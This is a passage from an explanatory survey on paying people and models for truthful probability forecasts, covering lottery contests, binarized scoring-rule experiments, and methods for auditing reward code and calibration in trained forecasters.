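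The lottery is poor at picking the best forecaster. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 100 entrants even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters, one event and some mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reports and always favours the more accurate forecaster can favour her more strongly than this lottery does. They also show that no such contest can use the log score to measure accuracy, because that score is unbounded.

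With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the chance of choosing the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honest reporting remains optimal as long as forecasters also believe the events are independent and every score is strictly below 1.

Convergence can be slow. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier loss of 0.18 and the other 0.20, the better one wins each lottery with probability 0.51 and needs about 6,800 events to have a 95% chance of winning the contest. An organiser with fewer events has to choose between honest forecasts and a winner who is probably the best forecaster.

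Exaggerated forecasts may still be useful to an organiser who only wants to average them. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors that, under one model of what forecasters know, the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Averaging honest forecasts can leave the average too close to one half, and exaggeration offsets this. But Witkowski and colleagues note that some other ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging and can use honest reports.

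## What experiments with people show

In theory, people who want a prize do best to report their beliefs truthfully when they are rewarded with chances of winning it. To test whether this works in practice, experimenters need to know what people believe, so most ask about events of known probability, such as drawing a red ball from an urn whose contents everyone can see. Any report that differs from the known probability is then an error, whether from strategy or confusion.

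### Lottery payment against the quadratic score

Hossain and Okui compared the binarized rule with the ordinary quadratic score in an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the contents of an urn with 100 balls in three colours and reported the probability that a randomly drawn ball would, or would not, be a particular colour. After ten unpaid practice rounds, each student made one paid report under each rule. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. The binarized rule either added 600 yen or took away 200, and an honest reporter had the same expected earnings under both rules.

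Reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. The improvement was significant for the whole sample and for risk-averse students, but not for the others, as we would expect if risk aversion distorts reports under the quadratic score.

In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. Under the quadratic score, even a risk-averse student does best in this task by reporting her honest estimate, and the two rules performed equally well.

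Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, point out that Hossain and Okui's students read about both rules together, which may have revealed the purpose of the experiment. Hossain and Okui also excluded some large errors from their analysis. Erkal and colleagues kept all the data and compared 60 students at the University of Melbourne who started with the quadratic rule with 60 who started with the binarized rule. The students reported on urns in which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 of the 100 balls were red. They also made nine choices between a sure payment and a lottery, which the researchers used to classify their attitudes to risk. The table covers the four urns that were not evenly split.

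| Risk attitude | Rule | Students | Average error | Average distance from one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | Quadratic | 34 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| | Binarized | 38 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Risk neutral | Quadratic | 16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| | Binarized | 15 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Risk seeking | Quadratic | 10 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| | Binarized | 7 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The two rules differed significantly only for risk-averse students. These students gave reports closer to one half than the other students did under the quadratic rule, but the three groups behaved alike under the binarized rule. Across all students, the average error was 0.13 with the quadratic rule and 0.10 with the binarized rule, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.050).

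On average, honest reports for these urns would differ from one half by 0.325, whereas reports under the binarized rule differed by 0.24. Lottery payment removed the extra shading by risk-averse students, but reports in general were still too close to one half.

### Telling people about the incentives

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report more truthfully when they know the binarized rule's incentives. A computer told participants the probability that it would choose a red urn rather than a blue one (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8), then chose an urn. Participants then reported the probability that it had chosen the red urn, so they only had to repeat the number. They did this in ten periods, using a slider, for a prize of $8.

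All 299 participants learned that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They differed in what else they learned:

- **Full information:** a description of the payment rule, the chance of winning under each outcome (updated on screen as the slider moved), and feedback after each period.
- **Calculator:** the same, plus a tool that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report.
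- **Description only:** the payment rule in words. The computer draws two random numbers, and the participant wins if the event happens and her report is above the smaller number, or if it doesn't happen and her report is below the larger one.
- **No details:** nothing more.
- **Feedback:** no details at the start, but after each period the chance of winning that their reports had earned.

The table shows how often participants reported something other than the known probability. For probabilities other than one half, the last column shows the share of all reports that erred toward one half.

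| Version | Wrong, all | Wrong when the truth was 0.5 | Wrong otherwise | Shaded towards one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback, first two periods | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Feedback, last two periods | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

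Only 15% of participants with full information reported the known probability every time, compared with 50% of those who got no details. Few of the errors were accidental slips. The average wrong report missed by 0.167, and 40.6% of reports on probabilities other than one half missed by more than 0.05. Of the wrong reports on these probabilities, 54% lay between the truth and one half, and 33% lay between the truth and the nearer end of the scale. This difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058), but the contrast with the no-details version is much clearer.

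Feedback made reports less accurate, mostly by making them more extreme. Between the first and last two periods of the feedback version, reports that were too extreme rose from 15.4% to 27.5%, while reports shaded towards one half rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. Danz and colleagues interpret the rise in errors as further evidence of a pull towards the centre, but only the smaller increase, in shaded reports, supports this.

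They also tested the incentives without asking for a probability. They showed 162 people 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red ticket and a blue ticket, and told them that the red one would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. The pairs offered the same chances of winning as the binarized rule, so the best choice was the pair that an honest report would earn. At 20%, 50.6% of participants chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one and 19.8% chose a more lopsided pair, so fewer than 30% can have chosen the best. At 30%, 38.3% chose a more equal pair and 18.5% a more lopsided one, so at most about 43% can have chosen the best. This was a harder test than the reporting task because nobody had told these participants how to maximise their chance of winning.

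Danz and colleagues propose two minimum conditions for behavioural incentive compatibility. Information about the incentives should make reports more truthful, and most people shown only the incentives should choose the option that is best in theory. The binarized rule fails both. A later review by the same team, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

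The plain quadratic score also failed to keep reports truthful. In an online test with 60 people per version, telling participants about its incentives raised the share of wrong reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. Unlike in the Melbourne experiment, risk attitudes did not predict who misreported, so risk aversion may not explain the shading usually seen under the quadratic score.

### Effects on research findings

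The same distortion can change the conclusions of a study about real beliefs. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 147 students from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and analysed the responses of the 142 who identified as male or female. The students added numbers for pay, chose between earning a fixed payment per sum and competing in a tournament, and reported their chances of placing at each rank in a group of four.

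When students got no details of the incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. With full details, the gap was 4 points and not significant. Adjusting for confidence reduced the gender gap in entering the tournament from 26 to 15 percentage points among students who got no details, but changed it from 36 to 38 points among those who got full details. A researcher who explained the incentives fully would therefore have concluded that confidence did not help explain the gap in entry.

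### Attempts to replicate the result

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre, which also held in their additional robustness checks. Because they used the same data, their report can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to collect new data from 140 people at a conference, using the odds of the UK National Lottery, but ended up with eight participants.

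Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* provides the main evidence on the other side. It compared the binarized rule, a price list (a series of choices between a bet and a lottery, equivalent to Karni's mechanism) and a version without details. Participants answered some questions alone and others in pairs, discussing the paired questions in a chat window. The chats let researchers see what people believed before they reported it, which experiments rarely allow.

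Errors on easy questions were much rarer than in Pittsburgh. When 12 of the 20 balls in a jar were red, 97% of people under the binarized rule correctly reported 60%, compared with 92% under each of the other versions. For a coin toss, the share who answered correctly was 85% under the binarized rule, 92% under the price list and 94% without details.

The chats contained little deliberate misreporting. Eight of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule at least once reported a probability that differed from their stated belief, compared with three of 61 under the price list and none of 31 without details. Mistakes more often came from confusion. One participant insisted that heads is always more likely than tails, and the pair settled on 55%. On harder questions that required updating a probability after seeing evidence, more than half the pairs answered wrongly under every version.

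These easy questions are a weak test of the pull towards one half, because the true answers were 50% and 60%, which left little or no room for reports to move towards it. In the Pittsburgh data, the pull was stronger for more extreme probabilities. Reports moved an average of 29% of the way to one half when the true probability was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7.

Healy and Kagel also ran a version of the Pittsburgh task online, with about 100 people in each of five groups, and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface. They had changed the participants, the illustrations and the calculator, and had replaced the slider with a box for typing a number. They warn against saying that the original result doesn't replicate.

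### Why people misreport

Some people got the answer wrong even when they knew nothing about the incentives. For probabilities other than one half, the error rate was 20.3% among people given no details of the incentives and 52.8% among those given full information. From this comparison, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38% of the errors under full information to confusion about the task itself.

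**Failure to combine the chances.** To see that honesty is best under the binarized rule, a participant has to combine her chances under the two outcomes into one overall chance, which economists call reducing a compound lottery. The calculator does this for her. It cut the error rate from 52.8% to 39.8%, removing about a quarter of the errors, and wrong reports no longer leaned towards one half. But only participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking seemed to benefit, so this difficulty may cause more errors than the calculator removed.

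Other evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The price list doesn't require participants to combine the chances, because in each row they only have to choose the option they prefer. Yet Healy and Kagel found that it performed only about as well as the binarized rule. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different mechanism, BDM, and attributed this to misunderstanding. Participants spent as much time on the task with the information as without it, so they had not simply stopped trying.

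The binarized rule penalizes small misreports only slightly. A misreport of 0.1 lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents with an $8 prize. In the Pittsburgh experiment, each report had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment, so the expected cost was about half a cent. With a penalty this small, other motives could influence reports, but its size doesn't explain why errors lean towards one half.

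The direction of the misreports may come from how the choice looks on screen. For someone whose belief is 0.8, lowering the report to 0.7 reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the event happens and raises it from 36% to 51% if it doesn't. Gaining 15 percentage points looks attractive next to losing 5, even though the loss is four times as likely to matter. Healy and Kagel point out that any truthful rule must have this asymmetry, since the larger gain in the less likely outcome has to balance the smaller loss in the more likely one.

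Some people may understand the trade-off and still prefer to hedge, so that their chances are similar whatever happens. In the Pittsburgh questionnaire, several participants said they stayed at or near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Expected utility theory doesn't allow for this preference when there is only one prize. An honest report of 0.8 would have given an 84% chance overall, but the questionnaire can't show whether these participants knew that. One of them chose the guaranteed 75% by mistake rather than preference, believing it was the best way to make money.

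**The interface.** Healy and Kagel suspect that the slider encouraged inexact answers and that the changing payment figures distracted people from the known probability. The slider alone can't explain the difference between the Pittsburgh versions, because participants who got no details used it too. The payment figures remain a plausible cause, because participants who read a description of the rule but never saw the figures did almost as well as those who got no details.

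Another experiment by Healy and Kagel suggests that incentives may have little effect on whether people report honestly. They gave 60 people a lottery version of the improper linear score, under which the best report for the jar with 60% red balls is 100%. Reporting 100% would have raised the chance of winning from 52% to 60%, yet 90% of individuals and all the pairs reported 60%. Healy and Kagel attribute this partly to an aversion to lying. If they are right, accurate reports under a proper rule are not good evidence that its incentives work.

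### Does lottery payment make people risk neutral?

Economists argued about lottery payment long before the binarized rule. In 1999, Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink reported that lottery payment did not make people behave as if they were risk neutral. According to Hossain and Okui, lottery rewards did much worse than money in that experiment, but they present their own results as evidence against the 1999 conclusion.

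Glenn Harrison and his co-authors have also defended lottery payment. They found that it induced risk neutrality in simple choices between lotteries with known probabilities, then tested it on subjective beliefs in a 2014 experiment. People paid in chances of a prize gave different reports from people paid in money under the same quadratic score. Healy and Kagel summarise the result as lottery payment doing as well as a quadratic score corrected for risk aversion, and both doing better than the uncorrected score. Harrison and his co-authors do not claim that lottery payment works in every setting.

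The later experiments suggest that both sides may be partly right. In Melbourne, risk-averse students behaved like everyone else once they were competing for a fixed prize, and in Pittsburgh, risk attitudes did not predict misreporting under the binarized rule. Lottery payment therefore seems to remove the effect of risk aversion. But to act as if they were risk neutral, people must also maximise their overall chance of winning, and many don't.

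### Paying for beliefs or just asking

If incentives can make reports worse, it may be better not to use them. Earlier laboratory studies mostly found that paying for accuracy helped, though Healy and Kagel list a 2004 experiment in which the quadratic score did no better than offering no incentive. They also note that unpaid reports tend to be noisier and include more default answers such as 50%.

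*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) reports an online experiment comparing the binarized rule, a version of Karni's mechanism and unpaid introspection, in which people state what they believe. Both paid methods took more time and effort than introspection and were less accurate. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors, while Karni's mechanism reduced accuracy by less. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under Karni's mechanism, but not under the binarized rule.

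An unpaid question is therefore a sensible default for a short online survey about matters on which people have no reason to mislead. Payment is easier to justify when a forecaster has to do research or might gain from a false report. Experiments with known probabilities provide little evidence about these situations, because participants have nothing to find out and no outside interest in the answer.

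When payment is necessary, it is safest to tell people truthfully that an honest report gives them the best chance of winning, and to keep payment figures off the screen where they answer. Healy and Kagel recommend a price list and would explain it only in the instructions. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding incentives, since incentives are meant to influence people who know about them. Offering the details on request could be a compromise, although only one of the 60 participants in Danz and colleagues' no-details version asked for them.

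Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision. If a decision depends only on whether a probability is above 30%, a researcher can ask that question directly and make a wrong answer more costly. This doesn't help someone who needs the exact probability.

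## How to check whether reports are truthful

An auditor can't compare reports with beliefs directly, but she can work out which report the payment scheme or training code rewards, see what the reporter states when the probability is known, and change the scheme to find the cause of any difference. She should read the code first, because that is faster than waiting for outcomes.

### List the operations

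The auditor lists every operation applied to the score between the report and the final payment or model update, and checks whether each one is linear and whether it depends on the outcome. For a risk-neutral reporter, the harmless operations are adding an amount that the report can't affect and multiplying by a positive number that is the same for every outcome. Nonlinear operations usually change the best report.

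Ye and colleagues describe their code in enough detail to make such a list. This is the one for their run with the log score and the standard GRPO division:

| Operation | Linear? | Depends on the outcome? | Effect on the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative probabilities to 0 and rescale the rest to sum to 1 | Acts on the report | No | None for a valid report |
| Floor the log score at ln 0.001 | No | Takes effect only under some outcomes | Very low beliefs become 0 |
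| Subtract penalties for bad formatting | Yes | No | None if the model can format an honest answer |
| Subtract the group mean | Yes | Yes, but only adds an amount | None |
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | Yes, within a group | Yes, the multiplier does | Distorted |
| Limit the policy ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 | Acts on the update | Through the advantage | No bias found in tests of similar limits |

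The proof used for the entry on formatting doesn't cover division by the group's standard deviation. A badly formatted answer raises that standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of every other answer in the group.

For a paid forecaster, the list should include minimum payments, prizes for the top scorer and any stake she has in the event.

Code doesn't always match its description, so it is worth testing with artificial reports before training. The auditor picks a probability such as 0.7, draws outcomes at that rate, and calculates the average advantage of each report from 0.01 to 0.99. If a report other than 0.7 has the highest average, the objective is distorted, whatever the model later learns. Bereket and Leskovec did a test of this kind when they calculated simulated advantages for several distributions of reports. An auditor should also try several, because the distortion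 can depend on how widely the reports are spread.

### Test on known probabilities

The next step is to ask for reports on events whose probability the auditor knows. Urns and coin tosses work for people, but a language model needs cases where the probability is less obvious. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) provides short memos, written from fixed templates, each with a known exact probability. A developer can also use the same reward code to train a small model on simulated events, as Bereket and Leskovec did.

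*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second way to infer a model's belief, from the labels it chooses. In tests covering 49 different true probabilities, the model sees a set of examples and reports the probability that a new case is positive. In separate prompts, it chooses a label under nine thresholds, which depend on the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. If the penalty is 7 for a false alarm and 3 for a miss, the positive label is worth choosing only above a probability of 0.7. A model that chooses it but reports 0.64 may be understating its belief.

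The auditor then plots the reports against the true probabilities. Each distortion tends to leave its own pattern:

| Distortion | Pattern in the reports |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion | A smooth pull towards one half |
| Risk seeking over outcomes | A smooth push towards 0 and 1, or a jump to them if it is strong |
| CVaR | A pile at exactly one half, with shaded reports on either side |
| Floored log score | A pile at 0, a gap just above it, then honest reports; the mirror image near 1 |
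| Group normalisation | Piles at the lowest and highest allowed reports |
| Risk seeking over samples | Scattered answers to the same question, with the correct average |
| Best-of-k | Scattered answers to the same question, with the correct median |

An auditor can detect scatter only by asking the same question many times and keeping the individual answers. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* averages five answers for each true probability, which reduces the effect of example order but would also hide scatter.

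A pattern in the reports narrows down the possible causes but doesn't prove any one of them. For example, clipping the log score at −1 produces the same two clusters of reports as group normalisation, and people often say 50% simply because they have no idea what to answer.

### Fit a line in log-odds

For smooth distortions, a straight line summarises the plot:

logit q = intercept + slope × logit p.

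When reported log odds are plotted against true log odds, honest reports lie on a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Under the log score and exponential utility, risk aversion changes the slope to 1/(1 + ab), so a slope of 0.5 means ab = 1. A stake in the event, like the farmer's in a drought, changes the intercept instead. If the stake doubles the reported odds, the intercept rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. A test with an urn can't detect this shift, because the reporter has no stake in the colour of a ball.

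The auditor should count reports of exactly 0 and 1 separately, since their log-odds are infinite. She should also look at the plot before relying on the fitted line, because the line can pass between two clusters of points without fitting either.

When the true probabilities are unknown, the check can use outcomes instead. Guthrie and Franck (*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, 2023) fit a line that uses the report to predict how often the event happens. The first line predicted the report from the true probability, so shading that halves the log-odds gives a slope of 1/2 on that line but 2 on this one. Anyone comparing published slopes needs to know which line they come from.

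### Separate reliability from resolution

To see what kind of error the reports contain, the auditor can calculate the three terms of the Murphy decomposition. Sort n reports into bins. Bin k has nₖ reports, which average xₖ, and its events happen with frequency fₖ. If f is the overall frequency, then

average Brier loss = Σ(nₖ/n)(xₖ − fₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/n)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. The formula is exact when all the reports in a bin are equal. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the same kind of split for other proper scores.

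Suppose there are four groups of 100 events, and the events in each group happen 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time, respectively. The overall frequency is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.25. A risk-averse reporter who halves her log-odds reports 0.75, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.25. Her reports are off by 0.15 in two groups and by about 0.05 in the other two, so reliability is the average of 0.0225 and 0.0025, or about 0.012. Resolution is 0.085, the same as for an honest reporter, because she still gives each group a different report.

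| Reporter | Reports | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss | Accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90, 0.60, 0.40, 0.10 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 75% | 0.825 |
| Risk averse | 0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.177 | 75% | 0.825 |
| CVaR, level 0.5 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.175 | 70% | 0.800 |
| Group normalisation | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.245 | 75% | 0.750 |

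(Accuracy counts a report of one half as half right. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened had a higher report than one that didn't, with ties counting as half.)

Accuracy doesn't detect the faults in the second and fourth rows because every report stays on the correct side of one half. Ranking doesn't detect risk aversion either. As Guthrie and Franck explain, a ranking score doesn't change when a transformation keeps the reports in order, and it falls only when different beliefs produce the same report. Reliability can also mislead. The CVaR reporter's reports of one half are perfectly calibrated because half of those events happen, but they don't distinguish a belief of 40% from a belief of 60%.

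*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecaster beats someone who always reports the overall frequency only if resolution exceeds reliability. The group-normalised reports barely pass this test. High resolution isn't enough, because it doesn't depend on whether events given higher probabilities happen more often. In an example from *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a forecaster who reports 0 for everything that happens and 1 for everything that doesn't has the highest possible resolution. A program that swapped the two labels would also reverse the reports without lowering resolution.

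### How many events it takes

A small sample can make an honest reporter look dishonest. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated a perfectly calibrated medical model on samples of 100 patients. Where the model gave a probability of 0.9, the estimated frequency of the outcome ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across samples.

Another problem with binned calibration error is that it can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that detecting an error of 2 percentage points takes more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points show up reliably. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width.

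Fitting a line takes fewer events if the distortion is linear in log-odds. In simulations of this case, *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) found that a likelihood-ratio test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 detected miscalibration more often than the alternatives, including a test that groups reports into tenths.

Riley and colleagues calculate that 949 patients are enough to estimate a slope near 1 with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 takes 2,137. If beliefs are spread as widely as the predictions in their example, an auditor needs roughly the following numbers for an 80% chance of detecting shading at the 5% significance level:

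| Report for a belief of 0.90 | Slope when predicting outcomes | Resolved events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 170 |
| 0.81 | 1.5 | 390 |
| 0.86 | 1.2 | 1,600 |
| 0.88 | 1.1 | 5,300 |

Estimating the calibration slope takes far more reports when beliefs are close together. In the simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, the confidence interval for the slope was wider than 1 when predictions were tightly bunched, even when about 500 of the predicted events occurred.

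The sample size that matters is the number of separate events. Ye and colleagues had several forecasts of each event, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole events, keeping each event's forecasts together.

A favourable test result may be only weak evidence that reports are truthful. Guthrie and Franck calculate the probability that a forecaster is calibrated, starting from even odds. In their hockey example, they could widen the range of forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91% while keeping this probability at 95%, even though this roughly doubles the log-odds at both ends. Their measure is also lenient in large samples. With 1,000 forecasts, it can give a 95% probability of calibration on data for which the likelihood-ratio test would reject calibration (p = 0.02).

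### Change one thing at a time

To find the cause of a distortion, the auditor changes only the score at the start of the chain and collects new reports. For a model, this means retraining it. The table shows what should happen for yes/no events.

| Cause | Double every score | Add a positive constant | Switch from log to quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | No change | No change | No change |
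| Exponential utility | More shading | No change | Different amount of shading |
| Squashing curve | Reports change | Reports change | Reports change |
| Floor at −4.6 | More beliefs become 0 | Fewer beliefs become 0 | Honest reports |
| CVaR | No change | No change | No change |
| Group normalisation | No change | No change | Almost no change |

Rescaling the score shows whether its size matters, and switching to another proper scoring rule shows whether the problem is specific to one rule. Passing both tests doesn't show that a system's reports are truthful, because CVaR and group normalisation can distort reports and still pass both.

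Ye and colleagues' analysis suggests a sharper test for group normalisation, which is to deliberately distort the score by doubling it for events that don't happen. Reports should then fall. If they don't change, the division in the normalisation step has probably cancelled the doubling.

In training, the developer also has to rescale any formatting or drift penalties, or their weight relative to the score will change. A developer who switches scoring rules needs repeated runs, because in experiments by Turtel and colleagues, different proper scores produced noticeably different calibration even when training was undistorted.

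An auditor can get the most direct evidence by removing one operation at a time and comparing training runs with and without it. Both runs should use the same starting model, data and settings, and the auditor should compare them on questions that both answered in a valid format. Ye and colleagues, and Bereket and Leskovec before them, used this method to trace miscalibration to the division by the standard deviation.

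### Different causes of the same report

Even perfect data on people's reports can't fully identify their beliefs. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows that one report fits infinitely many pairs of belief and utility function, even when the reward is a chance of winning a prize. For example, a report of 0.6 fits a belief of 0.6 if the reporter has no stake in the event, 0.75 if the prize is worth half as much to her when the event happens as when it doesn't, and 0.43 if it is worth twice as much.

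Tsakas proves that one extra choice reveals the direction of the misreport. Suppose the event is a Democratic election victory, and the experimenter can make it slightly more likely by donating to the campaign. The reporter chooses between two coin tosses. The first either pays her a prize and makes the donation or does neither. The second either pays her the prize or makes the donation. Both tosses make the donation with probability one half, so her choice can't affect the election. She prefers the first toss only if the prize is worth more to her when the Democrats win, which also leads her to overstate their chances. The test doesn't show how large the misreport is, and it assumes she cares about the donation only for its effect on the election. Tsakas did not try it on subjects.

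With a model, the main difficulty is telling a distorted objective from poor training. A model that started out overconfident and has learned little can look like one that group normalisation is pushing towards extreme probabilities. Testing the untrained model and several saved versions helps, because errors should usually shrink during training under a sound objective and often grow under a distorted one. Errors can also grow under a sound objective if the model memorises its training questions, so running artificial reports through the reward code is better evidence about the objective.

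Poor forecasts may also come from poor evidence. Ye and colleagues tested this by saving the articles that the trained and untrained models found and giving them to models without search tools. Given the same articles, the trained model had a Brier loss about 0.06 lower than the untrained model. The articles found by the trained model also lowered the loss of all four models that read them, by 0.011 to 0.016. Training therefore improved both search and reporting, but the probability that the articles supported remained unknown.
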